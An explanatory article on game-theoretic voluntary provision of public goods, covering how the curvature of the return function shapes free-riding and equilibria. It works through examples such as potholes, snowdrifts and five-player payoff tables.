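# How diminishing and increasing returns to contributions decide whether voluntary provision of a public good can sustain cooperation

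## Voluntary provision games and the shape of the return function

A voluntary provision game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each member of a group chooses whether to pay towards something that all members will enjoy whether or not they paid, such as a street light or a campaign to keep a local school open. Economists, sociologists and biologists use the model to work out when self-interested individuals will still produce something of common benefit, and how far short of the best amount they will fall. The answer depends largely on the return function, which converts total contributions into benefit. A group typically ends up with some contributors and some free-riders if each contribution adds less than the one before, but tends to end up with everybody or nobody contributing if each adds more.

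The members pay for a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, by Julian Reiss (2021), gives the usual definition, which combines ideas that Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave put forward in the 1950s. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that it is impractical to keep non-payers from using it. National defence is the textbook case. Non-excludability matters more for the incentive to contribute, because someone who will get the benefit anyway has a reason to let the others pay for it. Economists call this free-riding.

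That incentive can do damage in two ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, by Garrett Cullity (2025), points out. Sometimes nobody contributes and the good never appears, which is a free rider problem without any actual free-riding. In other cases some people contribute, others benefit without contributing, and the group gets less than it could have had. The two are easy to confuse but call for different remedies, and which one a group faces depends largely on the curvature of the return function.

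### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

A two-person example from Reiss is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Bob and Sally each decide whether to pay for a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 25. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get 0.

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given everyone else's choices. If Sally pays, Bob gets 100 by not paying and only 25 by paying. If Sally does not pay, he gets 0 by not paying and loses 50 by paying. Not paying is therefore his best response whatever she does, which makes it a *dominant* choice. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game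 is for neither to pay, although both would prefer that both paid. A game with this pattern of payoffs is called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A free rider problem can exist even when not contributing isn't a dominant strategy. Cullity gives the example of a police service that millions of people support. One taxpayer may well gain by not paying. But if there were no police at all, the same person might find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group, because the first bit of protection is worth so much. Not contributing is then the best response when many others contribute, but not when nobody does.

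### The game and its two conditions

The general game has n players, each of whom contributes either one unit, at a cost of c, or nothing. If k players contribute, every player receives a benefit b(k), whether or not they contributed. The function b, called the return function, never decreases as k rises, and the cost to each contributor is c regardless of k.

Now take one player and suppose that k of the others contribute. Staying out pays b(k). Joining in pays b(k + 1) − c. What the player gains by switching from the one to the other is therefore

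private gain = b(k + 1) − b(k) − c.

The difference b(k + 1) − b(k) is the marginal return: the extra benefit that one more contribution brings to each single player, the contributor included. So a self-interested player contributes when the marginal return is at least c. (If it exactly equals c, the player is indifferent.)

The same switch also helps everyone else. Each of the other n − 1 players receives the marginal return and pays nothing for it. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, call the sum of these effects the external gain, and add it to the private gain to get the change in the whole group's payoff:

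social gain = n × [b(k + 1) − b(k)] − c.

A group of n players gains from a contribution that costs c when n times the marginal return to each player is at least c. If the marginal return is more than c/n but less than c, the group would gain from a contribution that no self-interested player wants to make. With five players and a cost of 6, this is true for every marginal return between 1.2 and 6.

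A contributor who drops out saves c, but the group then has one contributor fewer, so everyone's benefit falls by the marginal return. If that loss is bigger than c, dropping out leaves the player worse off. This is true even though a free-rider always ends up exactly c ahead of a contributor in the same group, since both receive b(k) and only the contributor gives up c. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, note that this gap is the same for every return function. The gap does not imply that contributing always leaves a player worse off, because it compares two players in one group and ignores how dropping out changes the benefit. Hauert and McAvoy describe dropping out at a loss as an act of spite, because the player accepts the loss only to inflict larger ones on everybody else.

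### Olson's argument and what it left out

Much of the modern debate goes back to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which Olson argued that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all its members are perfectly rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists at the time commonly assumed that it would, much as a person acts on a personal interest.

His derivation expresses the two conditions above in calculus. Let T be the amount of the good, V its value to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of the group's value that goes to one member. A member who buys the good alone maximises FV − C by stopping where F × dV/dT = dC/dT. The group as a whole would want to continue until dV/dT = dC/dT. If the n members are identical, F is 1/n, so the lone buyer stops when the last unit still brings the group n times what it cost.

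Olson concluded that small groups may provide themselves with some of a collective good, though usually too little. In large groups, each member's share of the benefit is so small that nobody contributes unless coerced or offered a separate private reward for doing so. This became known as the zero contribution thesis.

Twenty years later, in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, the sociologists Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) granted that the argument was powerful because it applied to unions, cartels and volunteer fire departments alike, but complained that this generality hid real differences between them. A handful of lawyers and willing complainants won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools on behalf of millions, whereas the Montgomery bus boycott needed mass participation. A theory that treats both as the same dilemma cannot explain why they took such different forms.

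They also objected that most writers on collective action, including Olson, had treated each decision as isolated. In the standard version of the dilemma, predictions about other people's behaviour are indeed irrelevant, because contributing loses money whatever they do. Oliver and colleagues assumed instead that people take account of how much others have already given. One contribution can then make the next more or less attractive, depending on the shape of the return function (which they call the production function).

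This criticism of the large-group conclusion seems right, but it is a little unfair to Olson's book. Olson expected the first unit of almost any collective good to be disproportionately expensive, because someone has to set up an organisation first, and he expected further units to become expensive again once a group's demands began to look excessive. He was describing a start-up cost followed by saturation, in terms of costs instead of benefits, and Oliver and colleagues themselves note that their curves can be recast as cost curves without changing the conclusions. But Olson mostly did not consider how one member's contribution affects the next member's incentive to contribute, since the member in his equations buys the good alone.

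### The linear case

In the simplest return function every contribution adds the same amount, m, to everyone's benefit, so that b(k) = mk. Putting this into the formula for the private gain gives

m(k + 1) − mk − c = m − c.

Under linear returns, a player's best choice does not depend on k, the number of other contributors. If m is greater than c, contributing is dominant and everybody contributes. If m is less than c, not contributing is dominant and nobody does. Partial contribution can be an equilibrium only when m equals c, because players are then indifferent and any number of contributors, from none to all, is a Nash equilibrium.

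The social gain is nm − c, which does not depend on k either, so the group also does best when either everyone or no one contributes. The dilemma arises when m lies between c/n and c, because everyone would then be better off if all contributed, but not contributing is each player's dominant strategy.

Laboratory experiments usually use this version of the game. In a typical example from Reiss, ten players receive €10 each and put as much of it as they like into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, so a player gets back only 20 cents for each euro he or she contributes. If all ten give everything, each leaves with €20. If one player gives nothing while the other nine give everything, that player leaves with €28. Each player does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and each keeps the original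 €10.

If the pot grows by a factor r before n players share it equally, a contribution of c returns rc/n to the person who made it. Not contributing is dominant when r is less than n, and the group gains from contributions when r is greater than 1. Hauert and McAvoy call r the marginal per capita return, a name more often used for r/n, and their remark that defection is the dominant strategy in the linear game holds only when r is less than n.

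When returns are linear, a person can lose by contributing even if the group would gain a great deal. Oliver and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would cost each owner $20,000. Legal work costing $100,000 would certainly save it. If the chance of success rose in a straight line with spending, each dollar would raise it by one in 100,000, which is worth 20 cents to the owner who gives it and $200 to the neighbourhood. The group's return is a hundred times that in the laboratory game, but the giver's return is the same 20 cents, so self-interested owners would again be expected to give nothing.

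Oliver and colleagues thought linear returns uncommon in collective action, because they allow for neither start-up costs nor saturation. Hauert and McAvoy also think they are probably the exception in nature, and find it striking that evolutionary theory and behavioural experiments have still concentrated on them. Researchers presumably use them partly because they are convenient. When not contributing is the dominant strategy, an experimenter can treat any contribution as a departure from narrow self-interest, without having to ask what the player expected the others to do.

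### Curved returns and the pothole

Most nonlinear return functions have one of a few basic shapes. Returns are *concave* (also called diminishing, decelerating or discounted) when each further contribution adds less than the one before. They are *convex* (also called increasing, accelerating or synergistic) when each further contribution adds more.

Oliver and colleagues illustrate the contrast between diminishing and increasing returns with telephone calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area with good connections, one call gives a 40 per cent chance of a repair. A second raises it to 70 per cent, a third to 80, a fourth to 85, a fifth to 88 and a sixth to 90. In a poor area with little political clout, the first 20 calls give a 1 per cent chance, and the next 20 raise it to 10 per cent. Another 20 calls worry the officials, and the chance jumps to 90 per cent.

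Suppose, for illustration, that a repair is worth $30 to each resident and that a call costs $1 in time and irritation. In the well-connected area, the first call is worth $12 to the person who makes it, the fourth $1.50, and the fifth 90 cents, which is less than the call costs. In the neglected area, each of the first 20 calls is worth about a cent and a half to the caller. Calls 41 to 60 are worth $1.20 each on average, which is more than they cost, but they can only happen after 40 people have made calls that were worth less to them than the $1 cost. This difference between the areas can arise even if their residents want the repair equally badly and are equally selfish.

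A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the neglected area's curve must eventually flatten. That makes it the lower part of an *S-shaped* return function, which is convex at low totals and concave at high ones. Economists generally take this to be the normal case. Oliver and colleagues accept it as a general description but think it fits too many cases to be of much use, because the outcome depends on how long the slow start lasts relative to what people can contribute. Their concave curve is an S with no slow start, and their convex curve is an S with a long slow start and a steep part that continues up to the most the group could give.

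*Step* returns are the extreme case, in which contributions yield no benefit below some threshold number and the whole benefit at or above it. The standard illustration is an election, in which one vote turns a minority into a majority. The classification of the step depends on the threshold. Peña and Nöldeke observe that the return function is concave if a single contributor is enough and convex if everybody has to contribute. It behaves like an S only if the threshold lies in between.

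### Five players

To compare the shapes directly, suppose that five players can each contribute one unit at a cost of 6. If all five contribute, each player receives a benefit of 25, whatever the shape. The average marginal return is therefore 5, slightly less than the cost, and the return functions differ only in how they spread the 25 over the five contributions. In the table, each cell gives a contribution's marginal return to each player, followed in brackets by the contributor's private gain.

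| Returns | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) |
| Concave | 9 (+3) | 7 (+1) | 5 (−1) | 3 (−3) | 1 (−5) |
| Convex | 1 (−5) | 3 (−3) | 5 (−1) | 7 (+1) | 9 (+3) |
| S-shaped | 2 (−4) | 8 (+2) | 9 (+3) | 4 (−2) | 2 (−4) |
| Step | 0 (−6) | 0 (−6) | 25 (+19) | 0 (−6) | 0 (−6) |

The third column applies to a player who expects two others to contribute, because theirs would be the third contribution. In the linear row, a player loses 1 by contributing whichever column applies, so nobody contributes, although each player would finish with 25 − 6 = 19 if everyone did and finishes with 0 if no one does. In the other rows, the right choice depends on how many others contribute. As contributions increase, the private gain from contributing goes from positive to negative under concave returns, from negative to positive under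 convex returns, and from negative to positive and back to negative in the S-shaped and step rows.

The group's condition is much easier to meet. Each marginal return counts five times, so a contribution that costs 6 is worth having if its marginal return is above 1.2. Under concave returns, the fifth contribution fails this test because it brings the group 5 × 1 = 5 and costs 6. The efficient level, the number of contributions that maximises the sum of all payoffs, is therefore four. Under convex returns, the first contribution also brings in 5 and costs 6, but the efficient level is five because all five contributions together bring the group 125 and cost 30. When marginal returns rise, testing contributions one at a time can give the wrong answer about what is good for the group, so one has to compare totals. The step function also requires comparing totals, because the first two contributions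 achieve nothing until the third arrives. Its efficient level is three, and any further contributions are wasted.

The cost of contributing matters as much as the shape of the return function in producing these patterns, and Peña and Nöldeke sort each type of function by how the cost compares with the marginal returns. If the cost in the concave row rises from 6 to 10, every private gain is negative and not contributing is dominant, as in the linear game. If the cost falls to 0.5, every private gain is positive and everyone contributes regardless of what the others do. The same happens in the convex row, which contains the same five numbers in the opposite order. That order affects what a player should do only when the cost lies between 1 and 9. With an S-shaped function, the cost can even change which simpler case the game resembles. If the first contribution already repays its cost and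 the last does not, the slow start no longer deters anyone and the incentives follow the concave pattern.

The pothole example works the same way. The first call in the well-connected area is worth $12 to the caller and costs $1, so calling is worthwhile. If reaching the right official took an afternoon that the caller valued at $15, nobody there would call either.

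## What a cooperative equilibrium is, and when one exists

A neighbourhood where nobody calls about a pothole is in equilibrium if no resident would gain by being the only one to call. Saying that a voluntary provision game "has an equilibrium" can therefore mean only that it has some outcome in which nobody wants to change their choice, or it can mean that somebody contributes in such an outcome. General existence theorems prove the first claim for almost any game of this kind, but they often leave the second open.

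The stronger claim is easy to check for identical players with a fixed cost c. If every marginal return is below c, no equilibrium has any contributors. If at least one marginal return is c or more, an equilibrium with contributors exists. It can be found by starting with the contribution that has this marginal return and adding contributors until the next one would lose by joining or everyone has joined. At that point, nobody gains by switching. In the five-player example, where the cost is 6, only the linear row has no equilibrium with contributors, since every other row contains a marginal return of at least 9.

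### What counts as cooperation

Peña and Nöldeke call an action cooperative if it meets two conditions. First, all players are better off when everybody chooses it than when nobody does. Second, a player who switches to it never lowers the combined payoff of the others, and sometimes raises it. Contributing does not always meet these conditions, and an equilibrium with contributors is not necessarily good for the group. The second condition concerns the external gain, and neither depends on the private gain, so an action can be cooperative without being a sacrifice.

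Contributing is cooperative in every row of the five-player example, because each player does better if all contribute than if none do, and no contribution reduces anyone else's benefit.

Peña and Nöldeke define a social dilemma as a game with at least one evolutionarily stable equilibrium (explained below) that does not maximise the players' expected payoff. A cooperative dilemma is a social dilemma in which one of the actions is cooperative.

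Earlier definitions conflict because they compare different things. In a game with two players and two actions, there are 24 ways to rank the four payoffs without ties. Martin Nowak's 2012 definition of cooperation requires only that mutual cooperation give a higher payoff than mutual defection, as it does in 12 of the rankings. Peña and Nöldeke's definition covers five rankings, and only three of those are dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game (where a player wants to cooperate only if the other does not) and the stag hunt (where a player wants to cooperate only if the other does). Eight rankings meet Nowak's criteria for a dilemma.

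A definition that Hauert and colleagues used in 2006 admits four, because it counts any game in which defectors do better than cooperators in the same group. For instance, with a cost of 0.5 in the concave row, a free-rider finishes 0.5 ahead of each contributor, so the game meets the definition, even though everyone contributes in equilibrium and this is also best for the group. It seems odd to call this a dilemma, and Hauert and colleagues described it as completely relaxed.

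With more than two players, "helping the others" also becomes ambiguous. Someone who leaves a crowded bar for a better one relieves the people left behind but adds to the crowd at the new place. Peña and Nöldeke count the move as cooperative if the relief outweighs the crowding, while stricter definitions require that nobody else be made worse off. The choice of definition affects whether a group can cooperate too much. Peña and Nöldeke construct a three-player stag hunt in which full cooperation is stable but the group would do better with less, which is possible only because cooperating sometimes hurts one of the other players. The definitions agree for a public good whose return function never decreases.

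### Pure, mixed and evolutionarily stable equilibria

In a *pure* equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice. In the concave row, for instance, exactly two of the five players contribute. Any pair can fill this role, so there are ten pure equilibria, and the players have to settle which two will contribute. In a *mixed* equilibrium, players choose at random with fixed probabilities, so all of them can follow the same strategy.

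Suppose that each of the other four players contributes with probability x. The private gain in the concave row is 3 − 2k when k others contribute, and on average 4x others do, so the expected private gain is

3 − 2 × 4x = 3 − 8x.

A player is indifferent when x = 3/8. If everybody contributes with this probability, nobody can do better by changing, and the group averages slightly fewer than two contributors. In the convex row, the private gain is −5 + 2k, so the expected private gain is −5 + 8x and the mixed equilibrium is at x = 5/8.

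These two equilibria respond differently to small changes in the contribution rate. In the concave row, if people contribute slightly more often than 3/8 of the time, contributing lowers their expected payoff, and the rate falls back. In the convex row, if the rate is slightly above 5/8, contributing raises their expected payoff, and the rate keeps rising. Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no rare alternative can beat it once everybody uses it. For games with two actions, a mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when the expected private gain changes from positive to negative at that point as x increases. So 3/8 is evolutionarily stable in the concave row, but 5/8 is not in the convex row, although both are Nash equilibria. Never contributing is stable if the expected private gain is negative when x is just above zero, and always contributing is stable if it is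 positive when x is just below one.

This concept suits animals, or strangers who have no way of assigning roles, better than a committee whose members may know which of them always do the work. The choice of concept can even affect whether a game counts as a dilemma. Suppose three players face a cost of 6 and marginal returns of 9, 5 and 9. One contributor and two free-riders form a pure equilibrium, since a second contributor would lose 1, although the group would do better if all three contributed. But the expected private gain is positive for every x, so always contributing is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, and by Peña and Nöldeke's definition there is no dilemma. Under a concept that allows players to take different roles, the game could still count as a dilemma, because the group can get stuck with one contributor.

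*Equilibrium points in n-person games* (Nash, 1950) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof assigns to each combination of strategies the set of all combinations in which every player makes a best response to it. If two strategies are both best responses for a player, so is any mixture of them, so this set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Since payoffs also vary continuously with the probabilities, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some combination belongs to its own set, and in that combination every player is making a best response to the others. The proof covers all five rows of the example, but in the linear row the equilibrium it guarantees is the one in which nobody pays.

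### A proof that works for any curvature

Voluntary provision games also have pure equilibria, and the proof is simpler. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, consider players who all receive the same benefit from the public good and each pay a cost that depends only on their own contribution. Define

P = b(k) − the sum of all players' costs.

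Suppose one player switches and the others don't. The benefit b(k) and the switcher's cost each change by the same amount in P as in the switcher's payoff, and nobody else's cost changes. So the change in P equals the change in the switcher's payoff. A function with this property is called a potential function.

If the players have finitely many possible choices, some combination of choices gives P its highest value. No single switch can raise P from there, so no player can gain by switching alone, and the combination is a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of b. (If contributions can take any value in a range, the highest value still exists as long as the range is bounded and includes its endpoints and the functions are continuous.)

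The potential also gives a way to find an equilibrium. If players take turns and switch only when they gain, P rises with every switch. P cannot rise forever among finitely many combinations, so the switching eventually stops at an equilibrium.

A potential function is not a measure of what is good for the group. Total welfare counts the benefit once for each player:

W = n × b(k) − the sum of all players' costs.

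P counts it only once. The table gives P for each number of contributors in the five-player example, followed in brackets by W.

| Returns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 (0) | −1 (19) | −2 (38) | −3 (57) | −4 (76) | −5 (95) |
| Concave | 0 (0) | 3 (39) | 4 (68) | 3 (87) | 0 (96) | −5 (95) |
| Convex | 0 (0) | −5 (−1) | −8 (8) | −9 (27) | −8 (56) | −5 (95) |
| S-shaped | 0 (0) | −4 (4) | −2 (38) | 1 (77) | −1 (91) | −5 (95) |
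| Step | 0 (0) | −6 (−6) | −12 (−12) | 7 (107) | 1 (101) | −5 (95) |

When one player switches between contributing and not contributing, the group moves one column left or right, so a number of contributors is a pure equilibrium if P is no higher in the neighbouring columns. In the linear row, each contribution lowers P but raises W by 19. This is the free-rider problem, in which each player acts as if to raise P although the group would prefer them to raise W.

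Myatt and Wallace describe the combination with the highest P as the choice of someone who paid everyone's costs but enjoyed only one person's share of the benefit. This person is the lone buyer in Olson's equations. Olson's calculation also applies to groups, because with identical players the amount a lone buyer would choose is always an equilibrium of the game in which everyone decides separately. An equilibrium with contributors therefore exists whenever one member would find it worthwhile to pay the whole cost of some amount of the good.

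An equilibrium need not maximize P, as the convex row shows. P is highest when nobody contributes, which is an equilibrium because no single player would pay 30 for a benefit of 25. Full contribution is also an equilibrium, because P would fall from −5 to −8 if one player dropped out. The existence proof finds only the equilibrium without contributions, which is worth 0 to the group, while full contribution is worth 95. Economists also use the potential to predict which of several equilibria a group will reach, but that requires further assumptions about how people adjust their choices.

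An equilibrium may have too few contributors but never too many, at least when the players are identical and the return function never decreases. In any pure equilibrium with contributors, the last contribution must raise each player's benefit by at least c, or its contributor would drop out. The group's total benefit is therefore at least nc higher than it would be with any smaller number of contributors. The extra contributions cost at most nc, because there are at most n of them, so the group would be no better off with fewer contributors.

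### Players who value the good differently

Myatt and Wallace assume that everyone values the good equally, but the proof also works when valuations differ. Player i's payoff is then vᵢ × b(k) minus a cost, where vᵢ is that player's valuation. Dividing the whole payoff by vᵢ does not change which choice is best for the player. It makes the benefit b(k) for everybody, so only the costs differ. Someone who values the good twice as much as the others behaves like a player with half the cost. The potential becomes b(k) minus the sum of these adjusted costs, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Welfare still has to be calculated from the original payoffs.

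This works only if the players' benefits have the same shape. Suppose two shopkeepers, Ana and Ben, each decide whether to pay 6 for a lamp at their own end of a shared alley. Ben feels safe with one lamp at either end, which is worth 10 to him, and a second adds nothing. Ana feels safe only with a lamp at both ends, which is worth 10 to her. If neither pays, Ben gains by paying, and Ana then gains by paying too. But Ben can now save 6 by switching off his lamp. Ana's lamp is then useless to her, so she switches it off too. This returns them to where they started, so there is no pure equilibrium. There is a mixed equilibrium, as Nash's theorem requires, in which Ana pays with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.6.

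Income effects can cause the same trouble when the good's value to a player depends on how much money that player has left. A new concert hall, for example, is worth little to someone who can no longer afford a ticket. Benefit and cost then no longer separate, and in general P no longer tracks each player's payoff. The cost of contributing can rise steeply as a player runs short of money without causing this problem, because it still depends only on the player's own contribution. Sometimes rescaling the payoffs restores the separation. If the payoff is the leftover money multiplied by the benefit, and both are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and preserves each player's ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. If no rescaling works, proving that an equilibrium exists requires a different argument.

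### Concave games and uniqueness

*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives one such argument for games in which players choose amounts from a continuous range. Each player's payoff must be concave in that player's own choice, so that each further increase is no more attractive than the last. Payoffs need not separate into benefit and cost, and players can differ in almost any way, so the theorem covers many games with income effects. But convex or S-shaped returns can violate the concavity condition. A player's best response can then jump from nothing to a large contribution as the others give slightly more, and fixed-point proofs for pure strategies do not allow for such jumps.

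Rosen also proved that the equilibrium is unique under a stricter form of concavity. Roughly, a player's own contribution must affect that player's incentives more strongly than other people's contributions do. The simplest public goods game narrowly fails this condition. If every unit costs 6 whoever gives it, then in equilibrium everyone who contributes must face a marginal return of exactly 6. That fixes the total, but any division of it among the contributors is an equilibrium. If each player's cost per unit rises with each unit they give, every player stops where the next unit would cost more than it returns, and with concave returns there is only one equilibrium.

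A unique equilibrium is harder to guarantee when people benefit only from the efforts of those they are connected to. Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, study goods such as open-source software and Wikipedia articles, where one person's work may be useful to some users and irrelevant to others. Each player receives a concave benefit from a weighted sum of everyone's efforts and has a convex cost of effort. They prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, but it may not be unique. In their example, four players form two pairs, and each player benefits from their own effort and the other pair's, but not from their partner's. For suitable costs, there is one equilibrium in which the first pair does all the work while the second free-rides, and another in which the roles are reversed.

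Cheng and colleagues then build on Rosen's conditions to look for ones that rule this out. With enough curvature, the equilibrium is unique and close to the efficient outcome if players hardly affect one another. It can also be unique at the opposite extreme, where everyone benefits almost equally from everyone's effort. There, players come close to maximising a potential that counts the benefit once instead of once for each of the n players, and they can free-ride as before.

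The conditions are demanding. In one application, the links are random and both benefits and costs are quadratic. With 100 players who each benefit from about one other on average, the formula requires the cost curve to bend about 50 times as sharply as the benefit curve, and even then it guarantees a unique equilibrium only with a probability of at least one half. The required ratio grows with the square root of the number of players. These are sufficient conditions, so many networks that fail them may still have a unique equilibrium.

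### When contributions encourage contributions

Convex returns require a different method, which the mathematician Donald Topkis developed for games of strategic complements. In these games, each player's incentive to contribute grows as others contribute more. The method applies even when payoffs are not concave and players' benefits have different shapes.

The argument starts with everybody contributing as little as possible. At each step, all players switch to their best responses at once. Nobody can contribute less at the first step, so contributions stay the same or rise, and any rise gives the others more reason to raise theirs. Contributions therefore never fall, and they stop rising at the smallest equilibrium. Starting from the highest contributions and moving down leads in the same way to the largest equilibrium, and all others lie in between. In the convex row of the five-player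 example, neither process moves at all. A first contributor would lose 5, so zero contributors is an equilibrium, and a player who left a group of five contributors would lose 3, so five contributors is also an equilibrium.

Finding the largest equilibrium is a more direct way than the other methods to determine whether anyone contributes in equilibrium, because an equilibrium with contributions exists exactly when the largest one includes a positive contribution. When contributions also benefit everyone else, no player prefers any other equilibrium to the largest.

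With concave returns the argument fails, because other people's contributions weaken a player's reason to contribute (the contributions are strategic substitutes). If all five players in the concave row start by contributing nothing and respond simultaneously, each can gain 3 by contributing, so they all contribute. With four others contributing, each player then loses 5 by contributing, so they all stop, and the cycle repeats forever. If they move one at a time instead, the potential function guarantees that they reach an equilibrium.

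### Players who do not know each other's valuations

So far, we have assumed that players know what the good is worth to each other. If valuations are private, a strategy is a rule that assigns a contribution to each valuation a player might have. The potential argument still works if there are finitely many possible valuations and the players agree on their probabilities, because we can then average P over the valuations. If valuations can take any value in a range, players choose among infinitely many rules, and the simple finite proof no longer applies.

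Economists have instead looked for *monotone* equilibria, in which people who value the good more contribute at least as much as those who value it less. Susan Athey proved in 2001 that these exist if a higher valuation always makes larger actions more attractive to a player, and David McAdams and Philip Reny later extended the result. Athey's condition holds for a public good whether returns to contributions are diminishing, constant or increasing, because a higher valuation multiplies the benefit of any extra contribution.

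But curvature affects what such an equilibrium looks like. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether observed contributions could have come from one. For each contribution, the paper infers the valuation at which it would satisfy the condition for a best response. In a strictly increasing equilibrium, these valuations must rise with the contributions. If returns are strictly concave, they rise whatever people give, so the test cannot reject such an equilibrium. If the curvature changes sign, whether they rise depends on how much the others give.

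In their example, two players can each give between 0 and 1, and returns are convex up to a total of 0.5 and concave beyond it. If large contributions are more common than small ones, with an average of 7/12, the inferred valuations rise with the contribution over the whole range, and a strictly increasing equilibrium fits. If small contributions are more common and the average is 5/12, the inferred valuations fall for contributions below 1/12. A player who expected the other to give 5/12 on average would never choose an amount in that range, because giving slightly more or slightly less would be better. In this second case, contributions spread over the whole range therefore cannot come from a strictly increasing equilibrium.

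When a player is unsure how much the others will give, the curvature that matters is the average over all the amounts they might give. The same return function can therefore be effectively concave for a player with generous neighbours, and convex at first for a player whose neighbours give little.

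## Concave returns: some contribute and the rest free-ride

Under concave returns, people stop contributing once another contribution would cost the giver more than the giver gets back. In the five-player example, this leaves exactly two contributors when the cost is 6.

That number falls as the cost rises, from everybody when the cost is below the last marginal return, 1, to nobody when it is above the first, 9. The efficient number of contributors also falls, but more slowly, because the group's total gain from each contribution is five times the marginal return to one member.

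| Cost of contributing | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors in equilibrium | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Efficient number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When two players contribute, at a cost of 6 each, every player gets a benefit of 16. The free-riders keep all 16, and the contributors are left with 10. If four contributed, the benefit would rise to 24, leaving the contributors with 18 and the one free-rider with all 24. Everyone would be better off, including the two free-riders who started contributing, whose payoff would rise from 16 to 18. But the arrangement would not last, because any contributor could save 6 by dropping out and would lose only 3 in benefit.

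### The contest over who pays

The two-player version is the snowdrift game, also called chicken. A snowdrift blocks a road, and a driver is stuck on either side. A clear road is worth 10 to each driver, and the effort of digging subtracts 5 from a driver's payoff. If both dig, they finish sooner, which is worth another 2 to each. A driver who digs alone gets 5, which is better than the 0 they both get if nobody digs. But if the other driver is already digging, a driver gets 10 by staying in the car and only 7 by helping.

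Peña and Nöldeke describe this game as one with greed but no fear. A driver does better by digging even if the other does nothing, so neither has to fear being the only cooperator, as they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each is still tempted to leave the work to the other. They extend the name to games with any number of players if contributing is cooperative and the private gain from it changes from positive to negative exactly once as the number of contributors rises. The concave row fits this definition, and so does the volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough. Many congestion problems also fit, with staying away from a crowded road or bar as the cooperative act.

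In the five-player game, each player belongs to four of the ten possible pairs of contributors and would prefer any of the other six. This gives everyone a reason to look unwilling or to be hard to reach when the collection starts. Suppose the players decide one after another, seeing the earlier choices. The first three can safely refuse, because the last two will then contribute. The fourth player contributes because doing so yields 10, while refusing would leave the fifth as the only contributor and yield only 9. The players who move first free-ride, even though all five have the same costs and benefits.

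If nobody can move first and roles cannot be assigned, the players may all randomise, each contributing with the equilibrium probability of 3/8. About 10 per cent of the time nobody contributes, and about 28 per cent of the time three or more players do. Each player's expected payoff is 11.8, compared with an average of 13.6 when exactly two contribute.

To find the best probability x for everyone to use, add the effect on the other players to the expected private gain of 3 − 8x. The expected marginal return is 9 − 8x, and four other players receive it, so the expected external gain is 36 − 32x. The social gain is therefore

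(3 − 8x) + (36 − 32x) = 39 − 40x,

which reaches zero at x = 0.975. That is higher than the four in five one might expect from an efficient level of four contributors. When the number is left to chance, it is better to aim high, because having three contributors instead of four costs the group 9, while having five costs it only 1. At x = 0.975 each player can expect 19.0.

Peña and Nöldeke generalize this calculation to prove that players in snowdrift games contribute too little. The private gain from contributing is positive below the equilibrium probability, and the external gain is positive at every probability strictly between zero and one. At any probability up to and including the equilibrium, the average payoff would therefore rise if everyone contributed slightly more often. The common probability that maximizes the average payoff is thus higher than the equilibrium probability.

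The economists Mark Gradstein and Shmuel Nitzan had proved this in 1990 for public goods with concave returns and a fixed cost. They also found that the expected number of contributors can exceed the efficient number when players randomise. In the snowdrift example, each driver digs with probability 5/8, so there are 1.25 diggers on average, although a single digger would give the pair the highest total payoff. Both dig 39 per cent of the time, and neither digs 14 per cent of the time. If both drivers must use the same probability, the best one is 15/16. There is therefore too much digging compared with a rota, but too little compared with the best lottery. Gradstein and Nitzan proved that this ambiguity disappears in sufficiently large groups, and also when the marginal return changes little from one contribution to the next.

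### Contributions of any size

Most donors can choose how much to give as well as whether to give. Suppose that n players each contribute any amount they like towards a total of G, and that each receives

2a√G − own contribution,

where a measures how much they value the good. The marginal return on a small extra gift is a/√G, which falls as the total rises. An individual stops giving when this equals 1, the cost of one more unit, and that happens at G = a². The group would want to go on until na/√G = 1, which gives G = n²a².

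With five players and a = 10, the equilibrium total is 100 and the efficient total is 2,500. If the total were below 100, any player would gain by adding to it, and if it were above 100, anyone who was giving would gain by cutting back. The equilibrium condition doesn't determine who provides the 100. If one player gives all of it, that player gets 100 and the others get 200 each. If they share it equally, each gets 180. So the contest over who contributes reappears as a contest over how much each player gives.

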